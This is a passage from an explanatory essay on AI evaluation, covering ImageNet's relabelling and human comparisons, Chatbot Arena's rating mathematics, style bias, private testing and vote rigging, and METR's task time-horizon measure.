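| VGG-19 (2014) | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
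| AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The best system's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which cancelled about five years of progress. With 10,000 images, chance could account for a difference of about one point. But the systems stayed in almost the same order. The new scores closely followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

For example, the line gives a system with 80% accuracy on the original images about 68.6% on the new ones. Its slope is 1.11, so each point gained on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one. If researchers had mostly been fitting their systems to the old images, the newest systems would have benefited most and should have lost the most on the new images, making the slope less than 1. Recht and colleagues could not exclude a form of overfitting that hurt all systems equally, but the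 progress from 2012 to 2018 was clearly not an artifact of repeated testing.

They suspected that the new photographs were simply harder, so they made two more test sets from the same pool to check. One used only the images that the most workers had accepted.

| How they chose the new images | Average share of workers who accepted the image | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the originals | 73% | −11.8 points |
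| At least 70% acceptance | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest acceptance | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs from Flickr, yet average accuracy varied by about 14 points between them. That is as large as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet and a few networks designed to match it. An obscure decision about how many workers must agree can therefore affect the score as much as the choice among those networks.

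Logan Engstrom and colleagues found in 2020 that a similar problem explained most of the original 11.8-point drop. Recht and colleagues had estimated each image's acceptance rate from about ten workers. Some images get a high rate by luck, so selecting images by that rate picks too many that are harder than their rates indicate. After correcting for this, Engstrom's group estimated that about 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained.

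These studies support using ImageNet to decide which of two systems is better at this kind of task, an argument that the computer scientist Moritz Hardt has extended to benchmarks generally. Work by Simon Kornblith and colleagues, which Recht and colleagues discuss, found that systems that did better on ImageNet usually also did better on other image collections after further training on them. The score is much less reliable than the ranking, and the claim to have passed humans depended on the score. If a change of photographs shifted every machine's error rate by ten points, the machines would keep their ranking, but the comparison between a machine's 4.94% and a person's 5.1% would hold only if people's error rates shifted equally.

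### Corrected labels and trained people

The labels were also a problem. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) took 10,000 validation images, ten from each class, and asked workers to choose among several plausible labels for every object. The original workers had judged only one proposed label. The study found that about a fifth of the images contained objects from more than one class.

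Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, produced new labels for the validation set. They used the predictions of several existing systems to propose labels for each image, had people judge the proposals, and kept every label judged valid. On the new labels, systems with better ImageNet scores still tended to do better, but the connection was weaker among more recent systems. They also scored the original labels as if they were a system's guesses, and the newest systems scored higher. Once a system is more accurate than the original labels, raising its score on them further may mean learning to repeat their mistakes.

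The most careful comparison of people and machines came the same year, in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020). In a project that took a year, the researchers first had people assign all the valid labels to 40,000 images from the original validation set and Recht's new one. They then trained five people on the 1,000 classes and compared their accuracy with that of a wide range of systems, counting any valid label as correct.

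Only the latest systems, from 2020, matched the best of the five people, which puts human-level accuracy five years later than the 2015 papers did. The result also depended on animal classes, and a large share of the machines' advantage in 2015 came from recognizing more dog breeds than Karpathy could. On the 590 classes that are objects, people were still about 4 percentage points more accurate than the best system on the original images and about 10 points more accurate on the new ones. Russakovsky and colleagues had seen signs of this weakness on objects in 2014. When they took the best entry for each class, accuracy was 97.0% on natural things and 92.8% on man-made ones, and "hook" and "water bottle" were among the hardest classes.

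People also scored the same on Recht's new photographs as on the original ones, while every system did worse. Engstrom's correction explains how harder images got into the test, but the machines' greater sensitivity to them was a real weakness. The study tested only five people, all trained for the task, so it does not establish what a typical person would score. It does show that whether machines have passed humans depends on the choice of people, classes and photographs.

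### Image recognition in 2026

The gap has since narrowed. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan and colleagues examined the best systems of the time, which had reached about 97% top-1 accuracy when any valid label counted. They reviewed the remaining mistakes by hand and decided that nearly half were not mistakes. Another 40%, however, were obviously wrong to human reviewers, including some errors that a person would not make.

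The original score is still in use, though most of the reasons for trusting it no longer hold. Volkov and colleagues report that top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition, and that most researchers still calculate it with the labels from 2012. A paper that uses corrected labels can't easily compare its results with those from more than a decade of earlier work. Language modellers similarly kept the odd formatting of the Penn Treebank.

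For their own relabelling, seven annotators revised the class definitions, studied groups of similar classes together, and drew boxes around all the prominent objects in each picture. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper actually showed a sidewinder, a very similar American snake. The annotators confirmed this by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

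The organisers had estimated in 2014 that 0.3% of labels were wrong, not 12%. Some of the difference comes from the revised definitions and some from effort, since few people checking 1,500 images would investigate a snake so thoroughly. If the 12% figure is right, a system that never repeated a wrong label could score at most about 88% against the original labels. Google's CoCa reached 91.0% in 2022, so it must have repeated some of the wrong labels, probably because it had also trained on ImageNet images with the same faults.

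With the new labels, systems trained on ImageNet's own labels gain at most 1.2 points, while multimodal language models, which learn from text and images of many kinds, gain 5 to 6 points, so the old labels had made them look worse at recognising objects than they are. But part of that gain may have arisen because the annotators were drawn towards the models' answers. They could see software suggestions as they worked, and in a second round of checking these came from multimodal models. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that risk, but an earlier study gave them a reason to accept it. When their trained annotators re-examined difficult images on which OpenAI's GPT-4o had disagreed with them, they adopted the model's answer, at least in part, about half the time.

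## Elo scores for chatbots: Chatbot Arena

Unlike an ImageNet photograph, which had an official label, a request for a polite letter to a landlord has no single right answer that a computer could check. By early 2023, people were asking chatbots for such things every day. Students and professors at UC Berkeley ran a website, Chatbot Arena, where users judged the answers. A visitor typed any request, read the answers of two unnamed chatbots side by side, and voted for the better one. The site then revealed the names. The organisers treated each vote as the result of a game between the two chatbots, as in chess, and calculated ratings from the votes.

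### A ranking from 4,700 votes

The group belonged to LMSYS, a research collective that had just released its own chatbot, Vicuna. In *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) explain that they wanted a ranking that would work even without enough votes on every possible pair of models, place a new model after fairly few votes, and put all models in a single order. Elo ratings seemed to meet all three requirements, because they predict results even between players who have never met. Anthropic had already used them in a paper on its own language models.

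The first list appeared on 3 May 2023, with nine models and 4,700 votes from a single week. It did not yet include the best-known commercial chatbots. Vicuna was first with 1169 points, ahead of Koala, another Berkeley chatbot, with 1082. Vicuna was the organisers' own model, but voters did not know which answers came from it. Zheng and colleagues also found that the win rates predicted from the ratings matched the actual ones fairly well.

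The founders were at first modest about the ranking, warning in an update later that month that the votes reflected ordinary conversations and might not reveal differences in rarer abilities such as complex reasoning. By 2024 their tone had changed. On a conference slide for *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" and listed Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the laboratories that had adopted the platform.

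### From Elo to Bradley–Terry

Elo designed his update rule for players who improve or decline, so recent games count for more than old ones. This caused trouble with chatbots, because the same votes could produce different rankings depending on their order. Suppose two models, A and B, both start at 1000, K is 32, and each wins one vote. If A wins first, it rises to 1016, then loses 17.5 points when B wins, so A finishes at 998.5 and B at 1001.5. If B wins first, A finishes ahead.

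The organisers initially dealt with this by shuffling all the votes 1,000 times and combining the ratings. They replaced that method in December 2023, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains. A chess federation has to update ratings as results arrive from many places, but Chatbot Arena had every vote in one file. Most models also stay the same after release, so there was no reason to favour recent votes. The organisers could therefore estimate all the models' strengths at once with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same method for chess tournaments in 1929.

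The model gives each chatbot a strength β. The probability that A beats B is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(β_B − β_A)).

This is the logistic curve of the chess ratings in different units. For each vote i, let p_i be the probability that the chatbot on the left wins, and let y_i be 1 if it did win, 0 if it lost and ½ for a tie. The likelihood of all the votes together is the product

L(β) = ∏ p_i^(y_i) × (1 − p_i)^(1 − y_i),

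and its logarithm is the sum

log L(β) = Σ [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)].

A computer searches for the strengths that make this sum as large as possible. This is the same as minimising cross-entropy loss, from which perplexity is calculated, except that the model predicts votes instead of words. With the best-fitting strengths, each chatbot's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Elo's rule moves the strengths slightly towards these values after each game, so the two methods usually agree.

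Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, B wins 60 of 100 against C, and A never meets C. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in both pairs, so each gap in β is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or 0.405. To put strengths on the Elo scale, the organisers multiply them by 400/ln 10, or about 174, which makes each gap 70 points. A is then 141 points above C and should beat it in 69% of votes. This prediction would fail if voters preferred C to A despite preferring A to B and B to C.

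The change of method hardly affected the ranking, but it gave better estimates of uncertainty, with wider margins for models that had few votes. It also required the organisers to treat each version of a model as a separate player. To their surprise, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1201 points and the June version 1152, a gap that corresponds to 57% of votes for the older model. The March version had left the site before many newer opponents arrived, so the organisers brought it back to check the result. After 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

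*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) adds a correction for unequal pairing. If the site shows one pair of models ten times as often as another, each vote on the common pair counts a tenth as much. This lets the organisers show closely matched or new pairs more often without changing what the score is meant to estimate.

As in chess, the results determine only the gaps between ratings, so somebody has to set the level of the scale. In their equations, Chiang and colleagues set the first model's strength to zero. On the public list, the organisers gave 1114 points to Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that the French company Mistral released in December 2023. Mixtral anchors the scale, much as the US Open did for American chess, and its score has no margin of error because nobody estimates it. A chatbot with 1507 points should win about 91% of votes against Mixtral.

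### Longer answers win votes

In 2024 some users wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked above larger models that seemed better. One possible explanation was that voters liked long, neatly formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the organisers estimated the effect by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz)).

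Here z is a difference in style between the two answers and γ is its estimated effect on votes. For length, z is based on the difference in length divided by the combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Other terms cover headings, bold text and lists.

Length affected votes far more than formatting did. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. The organisers scaled the differences between answers so that one unit is a standard deviation. An answer that is one standard deviation longer gains as many votes as it would if its model's score were 43 points higher.

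| Model (August 2024) | Rank | Rank after the style correction |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The top model kept its place, but others moved by up to 12 places, so part of the original order had come from how the models wrote. The corrected ranking is not clearly the true one, however, because the correction can remove real quality along with padding. LMSYS pointed out that an answer may be long because it works through a problem step by step, which also makes it better. The original ranking measures which answers people prefer, while the corrected one estimates which they would prefer if the answers looked alike. The organisers later made the corrected version the default.

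### What an 18-point lead is worth

*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives the overall text ranking for 31 August to 6 September 2026. The last column below is calculated from the scores using the rating formula. The words in brackets show how much a model is set to reason before it answers.

| Rank | Model | Company | Score | Leader's expected share of votes |
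|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1507 ± 5 | – |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | Anthropic | 1505 ± 4 | 50.3% |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Anthropic | 1504 ± 11 | 50.4% |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.7 (high) | Anthropic | 1502 ± 4 | 50.7% |
| 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) | Meta | 1499 ± 10 | 51.2% |
| 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | Google | 1494 ± 9 | 51.9% |
| 9 | Claude Opus 5 (high) | Anthropic | 1493 ± 5 | 52.0% |
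| 12 | Kimi K3 (max) | Moonshot | 1489 ± 5 | 52.6% |

The gap between first and twelfth place is 18 points, which gives

1 / (1 + 10^(−18/400)) = 0.526.

If users compared the two models 1,000 times, the leader would win about 526 votes and Kimi K3 about 474, counting a tie as half a vote for each. The difference is probably real, since the margins of error do not overlap, but few people would notice it in daily use. Confirming it by direct comparison would take roughly 1,500 votes, while confirming the two-point gap between first and second place would take about 120,000.

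The organisers now publish a range of possible ranks for each model as well as a single rank. Arena calculates a model's best possible rank by adding one to the number of models whose whole margin of error lies above its own. Kimi K3 could therefore have been as high as fifth. The leader's margin overlapped with those of five others in the top ten, so it could have been sixth or lower.

News reports of a new "best" model usually omit these details. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes one week in November 2024 when a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. In March 2025 Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro led by a significant margin, and took this as a sign of a highly capable model. The margin was about 40 points, one of the largest the site had seen. A lead of that size corresponds to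 winning 56% of votes against the runner-up, so a laboratory can truthfully say that its model came first even when almost half of voters preferred the other model.

### Who votes, and on what

The size of a gap also depends on what users ask. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model from Meta, on 30 requests from each of several topics, using another version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53.3% on film recommendations. Those win rates correspond to rating gaps of almost 600 points and 23 points. The samples are small, but the gap was narrower for films because both models could recommend a decent one, which left the judge little to choose between. An overall score averages over whatever mix of easy and hard requests users send.

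Chiang and colleagues expected the users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. Of the 240,000 votes they had by January 2024, 77% came from conversations in English. To check the votes' quality, they asked Berkeley graduate students to rejudge 160 comparisons, looking up facts where necessary. Users agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The organisers blamed most of the shortfall on users who overlooked factual errors.

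This test was easier than it looks because every comparison set GPT-4 Turbo against a much weaker model, and the experts preferred GPT-4 Turbo in 82% to 89% of cases. Excluding ties, a voter who chose GPT-4 Turbo every time without reading the answers would have agreed with the experts at least as often as the real users did. The result therefore provides little evidence about votes between models of similar strength, which decide the top of the list.

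Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI models, checked 500 of the site's votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It complained that users reward impressive-looking answers over correct ones. Surge AI competes with the site for customers, and disagreement would be high if many of the votes were close calls. Still, its complaint fits both the effect of length and the experts' finding about factual errors.

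### From student project to company

For its first year and a half, the project relied on university resources and sponsorship. Chiang and colleagues thank sponsors including Google and Microsoft, which had their own models to rank, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In September 2024, the ranking moved to its own website. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) presented the move as a way to give the ranking more independence.

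In April 2025 the organisers formed a company, LMArena. Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* quotes their promise that the ranking would never be biased towards or against any provider. A month later, LMArena announced $100 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). That month it also shortened its name to Arena, saying it had outgrown the "LM", for language models.

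The company began selling a service called AI Evaluations in September 2025. AI laboratories and other businesses pay for detailed analyses of how users judge their models, including samples of the feedback and a guaranteed delivery date. In June 2026 the chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that annualised revenue had passed $100 million, and recalled that the company had begun as a student project. By then users had cast more than 82 million votes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that revenue had more than tripled since December. Because customers pay by usage, the income is not guaranteed to recur.

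The companies that Arena ranks thus pay Arena. Bond rating agencies have worked this way since the 1970s, and critics blamed the arrangement for the generous ratings that mortgage securities received before the 2008 financial crisis. A seller of ratings wants to please its customers, but its ratings are worth nothing if people stop believing them. Two of Arena's investors had also put money into companies it ranks: Andreessen Horowitz into Mistral and xAI, and Lightspeed into Anthropic.

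Arena responds that companies can pay for analysis but not for a higher rank. When it launched the service, LMArena promised to evaluate all models by the same method, keep the public ranking free, and reserve a sizable share of comparisons for public and open models. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company cannot stop the test of a public model once it has begun. Arena also publishes its ranking software and a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check part of the calculation.

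These are real safeguards, and there is no public evidence that a customer has bought a better score. Users also cast the votes without knowing whose model they are judging, whereas a bond agency's own staff decide its ratings. The more likely danger is that Arena earns money when laboratories care about small differences in the ranking and test many versions of their models to gain them, so it has little commercial reason to discourage either. Arena also shares conversations from tests of unreleased models with the companies that made them, to help them improve the models. A laboratory that runs more tests therefore gets more examples of what voters ask and like.

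### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh and colleagues raised these problems in April 2025, before the paid service existed. Many of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the list, and others at universities including Princeton and Stanford. They became suspicious when one of Cohere's open models seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than commercial ones. They then collected data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models.

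Singh and colleagues' best-known finding concerns private testing, in which a laboratory could enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see how each one scored, and release only the best. The site never published the other scores. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included a separate ranking for models that read images. They found none from academic laboratories.

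Choosing the best of several scores favours lucky ones. To demonstrate this, Cohere entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine in between. Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice, but their paper gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 from testing 20.

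LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests of 3,000 votes each, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. An accompanying note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions varied. Arena is right about the size of the luck. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about six points, and the highest of 50 identical models will score about 14 points too high on average. The scores of Cohere's two identical copies differed by less than their margins of error.

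But most versions differ, and choosing among them brings a lasting gain. LMArena considers this good, because a benchmark ought to help companies find their best model. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the reply did not address the hidden scores, which give companies a reason to game the system and deprive the public of useful information. The disagreement depends on what "best" means. Picking the version with the most votes would be harmless if votes measured quality perfectly, but if they partly measure length and charm, a company that tests 27 versions will tend to pick the most charming one.

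Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in 34% of comparisons, while the highest share for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. LMArena answered that it shows the best models more often because users like them, and that open models accounted for 40.9% of comparisons, not 8.8% as the study claimed. The two sides disagreed mostly because they defined open models differently. The 8.8% figure covers only models whose makers also publish their training code or data. Adding the open-weight models brings the study's total to nearly 39%.

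The researchers tested whether the data helped by training versions of a model on different amounts of it. As the data's share of the training material rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 requests from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. On other tasks the benefit was small. LMArena pointed out that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not directly show a gain in human votes, but Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6% between ArenaHard's rankings and those based on human votes. Training that improves a model mainly on one site's requests fits it to the test, as Baidu's team tried to do on ImageNet.

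The two sides also disagreed about whether the rules were secret. LMSYS (2024) had published a policy on evaluating models, including unreleased ones, that March. Not everyone understood from the policy that a company could test many versions at once, and LMArena promised to say so explicitly. Since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a model tested privately has been labeled "preliminary" until it collects enough new votes. Arena did not adopt the study's first recommendation, to publish every score. Companies may still test several versions and see the results privately.

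### Llama 4

Meta's release of its Llama 4 models in early April 2025, a few weeks before the study appeared, was an example of what private testing can lead to. One of the models, Maverick, debuted in second place with 1417 points. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were puzzled, because the Maverick they could download did not seem that good. Meta had entered a different version, "optimized for conversationality", which gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. According to Surge AI, when asked what time it was, this version produced a bulleted list of options without answering.

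The organisers published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge for themselves. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, they wrote that Meta should have made clear that the model was customised, and that Meta's reading of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". They then tested the version that Meta had released to the public, which came 32nd.

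The two versions belonged to the same family and presumably had much the same knowledge, so tuning for voters probably raised the model's rank by about 30 places. This is a clear case of reactivity, and it also bears on construct validity. The votes accurately recorded what people preferred on the site, but they were a poor guide to which model was more capable, because Meta had found a way to make a model more popular with voters without much changing its capability. Arena now requires companies that offer a model on the site before its official release to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. This stops a company from entering one model and releasing another, but not from tuning the released model to please voters.

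### Rigged votes and fragile first places

Outsiders can also influence the ranking by voting. Chatbot Arena hides the models' names, so a dishonest voter first has to work out which model wrote which answer. In January 2025 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, some of whom ran Chatbot Arena, showed that a simple program could identify the model from an answer's wording more than 95% of the time. In a simulation, roughly a thousand votes were enough to move a model several places. The organisers added defences in response.

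The same month, Rui Min and colleagues showed that a cheater can raise a model's rank even by voting on other models. The Bradley–Terry model estimates all strengths together, so a vote between two other models also shifts the favoured model's position slightly, for instance by weakening a rival. In simulations, they raised a model's rank with only hundreds of votes by choosing each vote for its effect on that rank. Arena says that since September 2025 it has removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal. Chiang and colleagues had tested an early method of this kind on 25 users who typed nonsense or repeated themselves. It caught most of them, but someone trying to avoid detection would be harder to find.

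Even with honest voters, first place can depend on very few votes. In 2025, Jenny Huang and colleagues searched about 57,000 Chatbot Arena votes for those that most influenced the ranking. Removing two of them, or 0.003%, changed which model came first. This was a worst case, and removing two votes at random would almost never have this effect. The top two models were practically tied, so calling one of them the winner was nearly arbitrary. Larger gaps would take many more votes to reverse.

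Some errors come from the design of the site. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had interrupted to offer a second answer. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added terms to the Bradley–Terry model to correct for both, as it had done for length. The new votes also involved longer and harder requests than earlier votes, so scores from 2024 and 2026 come from different mixtures of questions, even though they share a scale and an anchor.

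### Bets and headlines

By 2026 people were using the score for more than choosing a chatbot. According to TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, the ranking influences funding, product launches and publicity. Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, has also run monthly markets on which company will have the best AI model. Under its 2025 rules, the winner was the company with the highest Chatbot Arena score at noon on a given day, with the style correction switched off. Ties went to the company whose name came first alphabetically.

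Betting markets on which company has the best AI model need a clear result, and a public ranking provides one for free. But bets pay out in full on a one-point lead, which the ranking's organisers treat as a tie. The style correction, a statistical choice on which reasonable people differ, can decide who gets paid. The markets also give strangers a reason to cast false votes, since the winnings from a large bet could easily cover the cost of a thousand votes. The market price contains information about which company will lead the ranking, but treating that company's model as the best is a convention of the market.

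### The gap between American and Chinese models

The most consequential use of the score may be in Stanford University's *AI Index*, an annual report that journalists and governments often cite. Its 2026 edition concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had effectively closed. Its main evidence was that in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese model by only 2.7% in Arena score.

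Percentage differences between Arena scores are meaningless because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. In early September the leader had 1507 points and Kimi K3, the best Chinese model, had 1489, a lead of 1.2%. The organisers set the scale by giving Mixtral 1114 points. If they had given it 114, the same votes would have produced scores of 507 and 489, a lead of 3.7%. Calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C is the same mistake, since the two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit.

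Converting points into votes corrects the mistake. At scores near 1500, a lead of 2.7% is about 40 points, so the American model would win about 56% of votes. The 18-point gap in September corresponds to 52.6%. People who compared the best American and Chinese models on the site did like them almost equally.

Other rankings from the same week give reason to doubt that the models were almost equally capable. IT之家 also lists scores for front-end development, where users ask for working web pages and vote on the results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 1797 points, and the best Chinese model, a new version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, had 1686. With a gap of 111 points, GPT-6 Astra would be expected to win 65% of votes between the two. For questions about code in ordinary chats, the gap was only 10 points. The American lead that week therefore ranged from barely detectable to large, depending on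 the task.

GPT-4's results on films and Python games suggest why. When both models can handle a request, votes divide almost evenly and reflect taste. As models improve, more of the requests in ordinary chats become easy for all of them, so their overall scores get closer even if they still differ greatly on hard tasks. Anthropic's models show the same compression. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the list in February 2026, had 1505 points in September, 12 more than Claude Opus 5, which joined in July. On the front-end list, Opus 5 was third and Opus 4.6 was not in the top ten. If the overall scores measured capability, they would mean that Anthropic's models got worse in five months, so an 18-point gap between countries cannot establish much.

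The gap between the countries also depends on when it is measured. GPT-6 Astra was new to the front-end list that week. The week before, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had been first and Kimi K3 second, and their scores in the new list are only 14 points apart. The American lead would have been negligible on the earlier list but was clear a week later. By 22 October the overall gap had changed too. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, which copies Arena's published data, gives 1517 points for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 1487 for Kimi K3, a 30-point difference that corresponds to 54% of votes for Gemini.

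## Task time horizons and capability indices

A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, and by 2025 new benchmarks were reaching that point faster and faster. No single test was easy enough for the models of 2019 and hard enough for those of 2025, so researchers had no common scale for comparing them. METR, a Berkeley research nonprofit that studies AI systems' capabilities and the dangers they might pose, responded with a measure based on the length of the tasks a model can finish. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, combined about 40 benchmarks into one score. Forecasters and companies already rely on both measures, though they are new enough that the decisions behind them are easy to see.

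### Timing people, then models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon and METR's method for measuring it in March 2025. The method uses 170 tasks that a computer can score, nearly all of them in software. Of these, 66 take a person a few seconds, 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are machine learning problems with a fixed length of eight hours.

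The researchers then timed professionals with an average of about five years' experience, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves because they had no timings for them.

Each model attempted each task about eight times. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

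p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes people, and β sets how steeply p falls as t increases. The time horizon h is the task length at which p is 50%. Chess ratings use the same logistic curve, but here the task replaces the opponent, and people's times fix its difficulty before any model attempts it.

A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to define it. When OpenAI's GPT-5 came out in August 2025, METR put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success but only 25 minutes for 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two figures are enough to draw the whole curve, which the last column below applies to five of METR's example tasks.

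| Task | Time for people | Success rate on GPT-5's curve |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds | over 99% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 98% |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 90% |
| Write a script that converts data files, working from examples | 56 minutes | 67% |
| Make a trading simulator 30 times faster | 8 hours | 26% |

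Extending the curve to 99% success would give a horizon of about 30 seconds, although Kwa and colleagues warn that they have too little data to measure such high success rates. GPT-5's horizon is therefore about 30 seconds, 25 minutes or two hours, depending on how often it has to succeed. None of these figures reflects how long the model itself spends working.

The choice of 50% affects the trend much less than it affects the horizons themselves. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon at 50% success had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. At 80% success, horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled every 204 days. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, which is nearly twelve doublings. This steady growth is not built into the method, which calculates each model's horizon without using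 its release date.

### Forecasts from the trend

METR presented the chart as a forecasting tool from the beginning. Its announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), predicted that in under five years AI agents would independently complete many software tasks that take people days or weeks. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to a horizon of one month (167 working hours), a length they chose partly because new employees begin to be useful after about that long. Their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029, or as early as 2027 if the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued.

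Others soon made their own extrapolations. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated from recent models that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.5 months. An increase from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 to a 167-hour horizon takes 3.8 doublings, which would be complete in spring 2028 at the original rate or spring 2027 at the faster one.

These forecasts have a mixed record. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, included a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last. A reader in tdo's thread pointed out that this curve required an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, almost ten times GPT-5's. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made the opposite mistake. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later METR estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude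 Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours.

By then the chart had a large audience. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that the whole tech world sometimes seemed to hang on the chart's latest update. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for general readers, describes it as a key reference in the International AI Safety Report, which experts write for governments. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the *New York Times* compared the trend to Moore's law, and the chart helped start a campaign to slow AI development. The campaign's supporters included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. In November 2026 OpenAI and Google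 were publishing time horizons for their models on their own employees' work. All this took about 20 months, while Elo's ratings took ten years to get from the American chess federation to the world one.

### Whose time, and on which tasks

How long a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues checked this on a few real changes to METR's own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor an hour could therefore take someone who knows the code 3 to 12 minutes. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the employees', so METR's horizons are best read as the time a skilled person new to the project would take.

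The method also averages only the successful human attempts, which on the longer tasks were 286 of 558. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failed attempts, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that stretches all the task times equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. ImageNet's rankings likewise held when a change of photographs shifted all the scores.

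The slope could still be wrong if the people who attempted the hardest tasks were the most skilled, because their times would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

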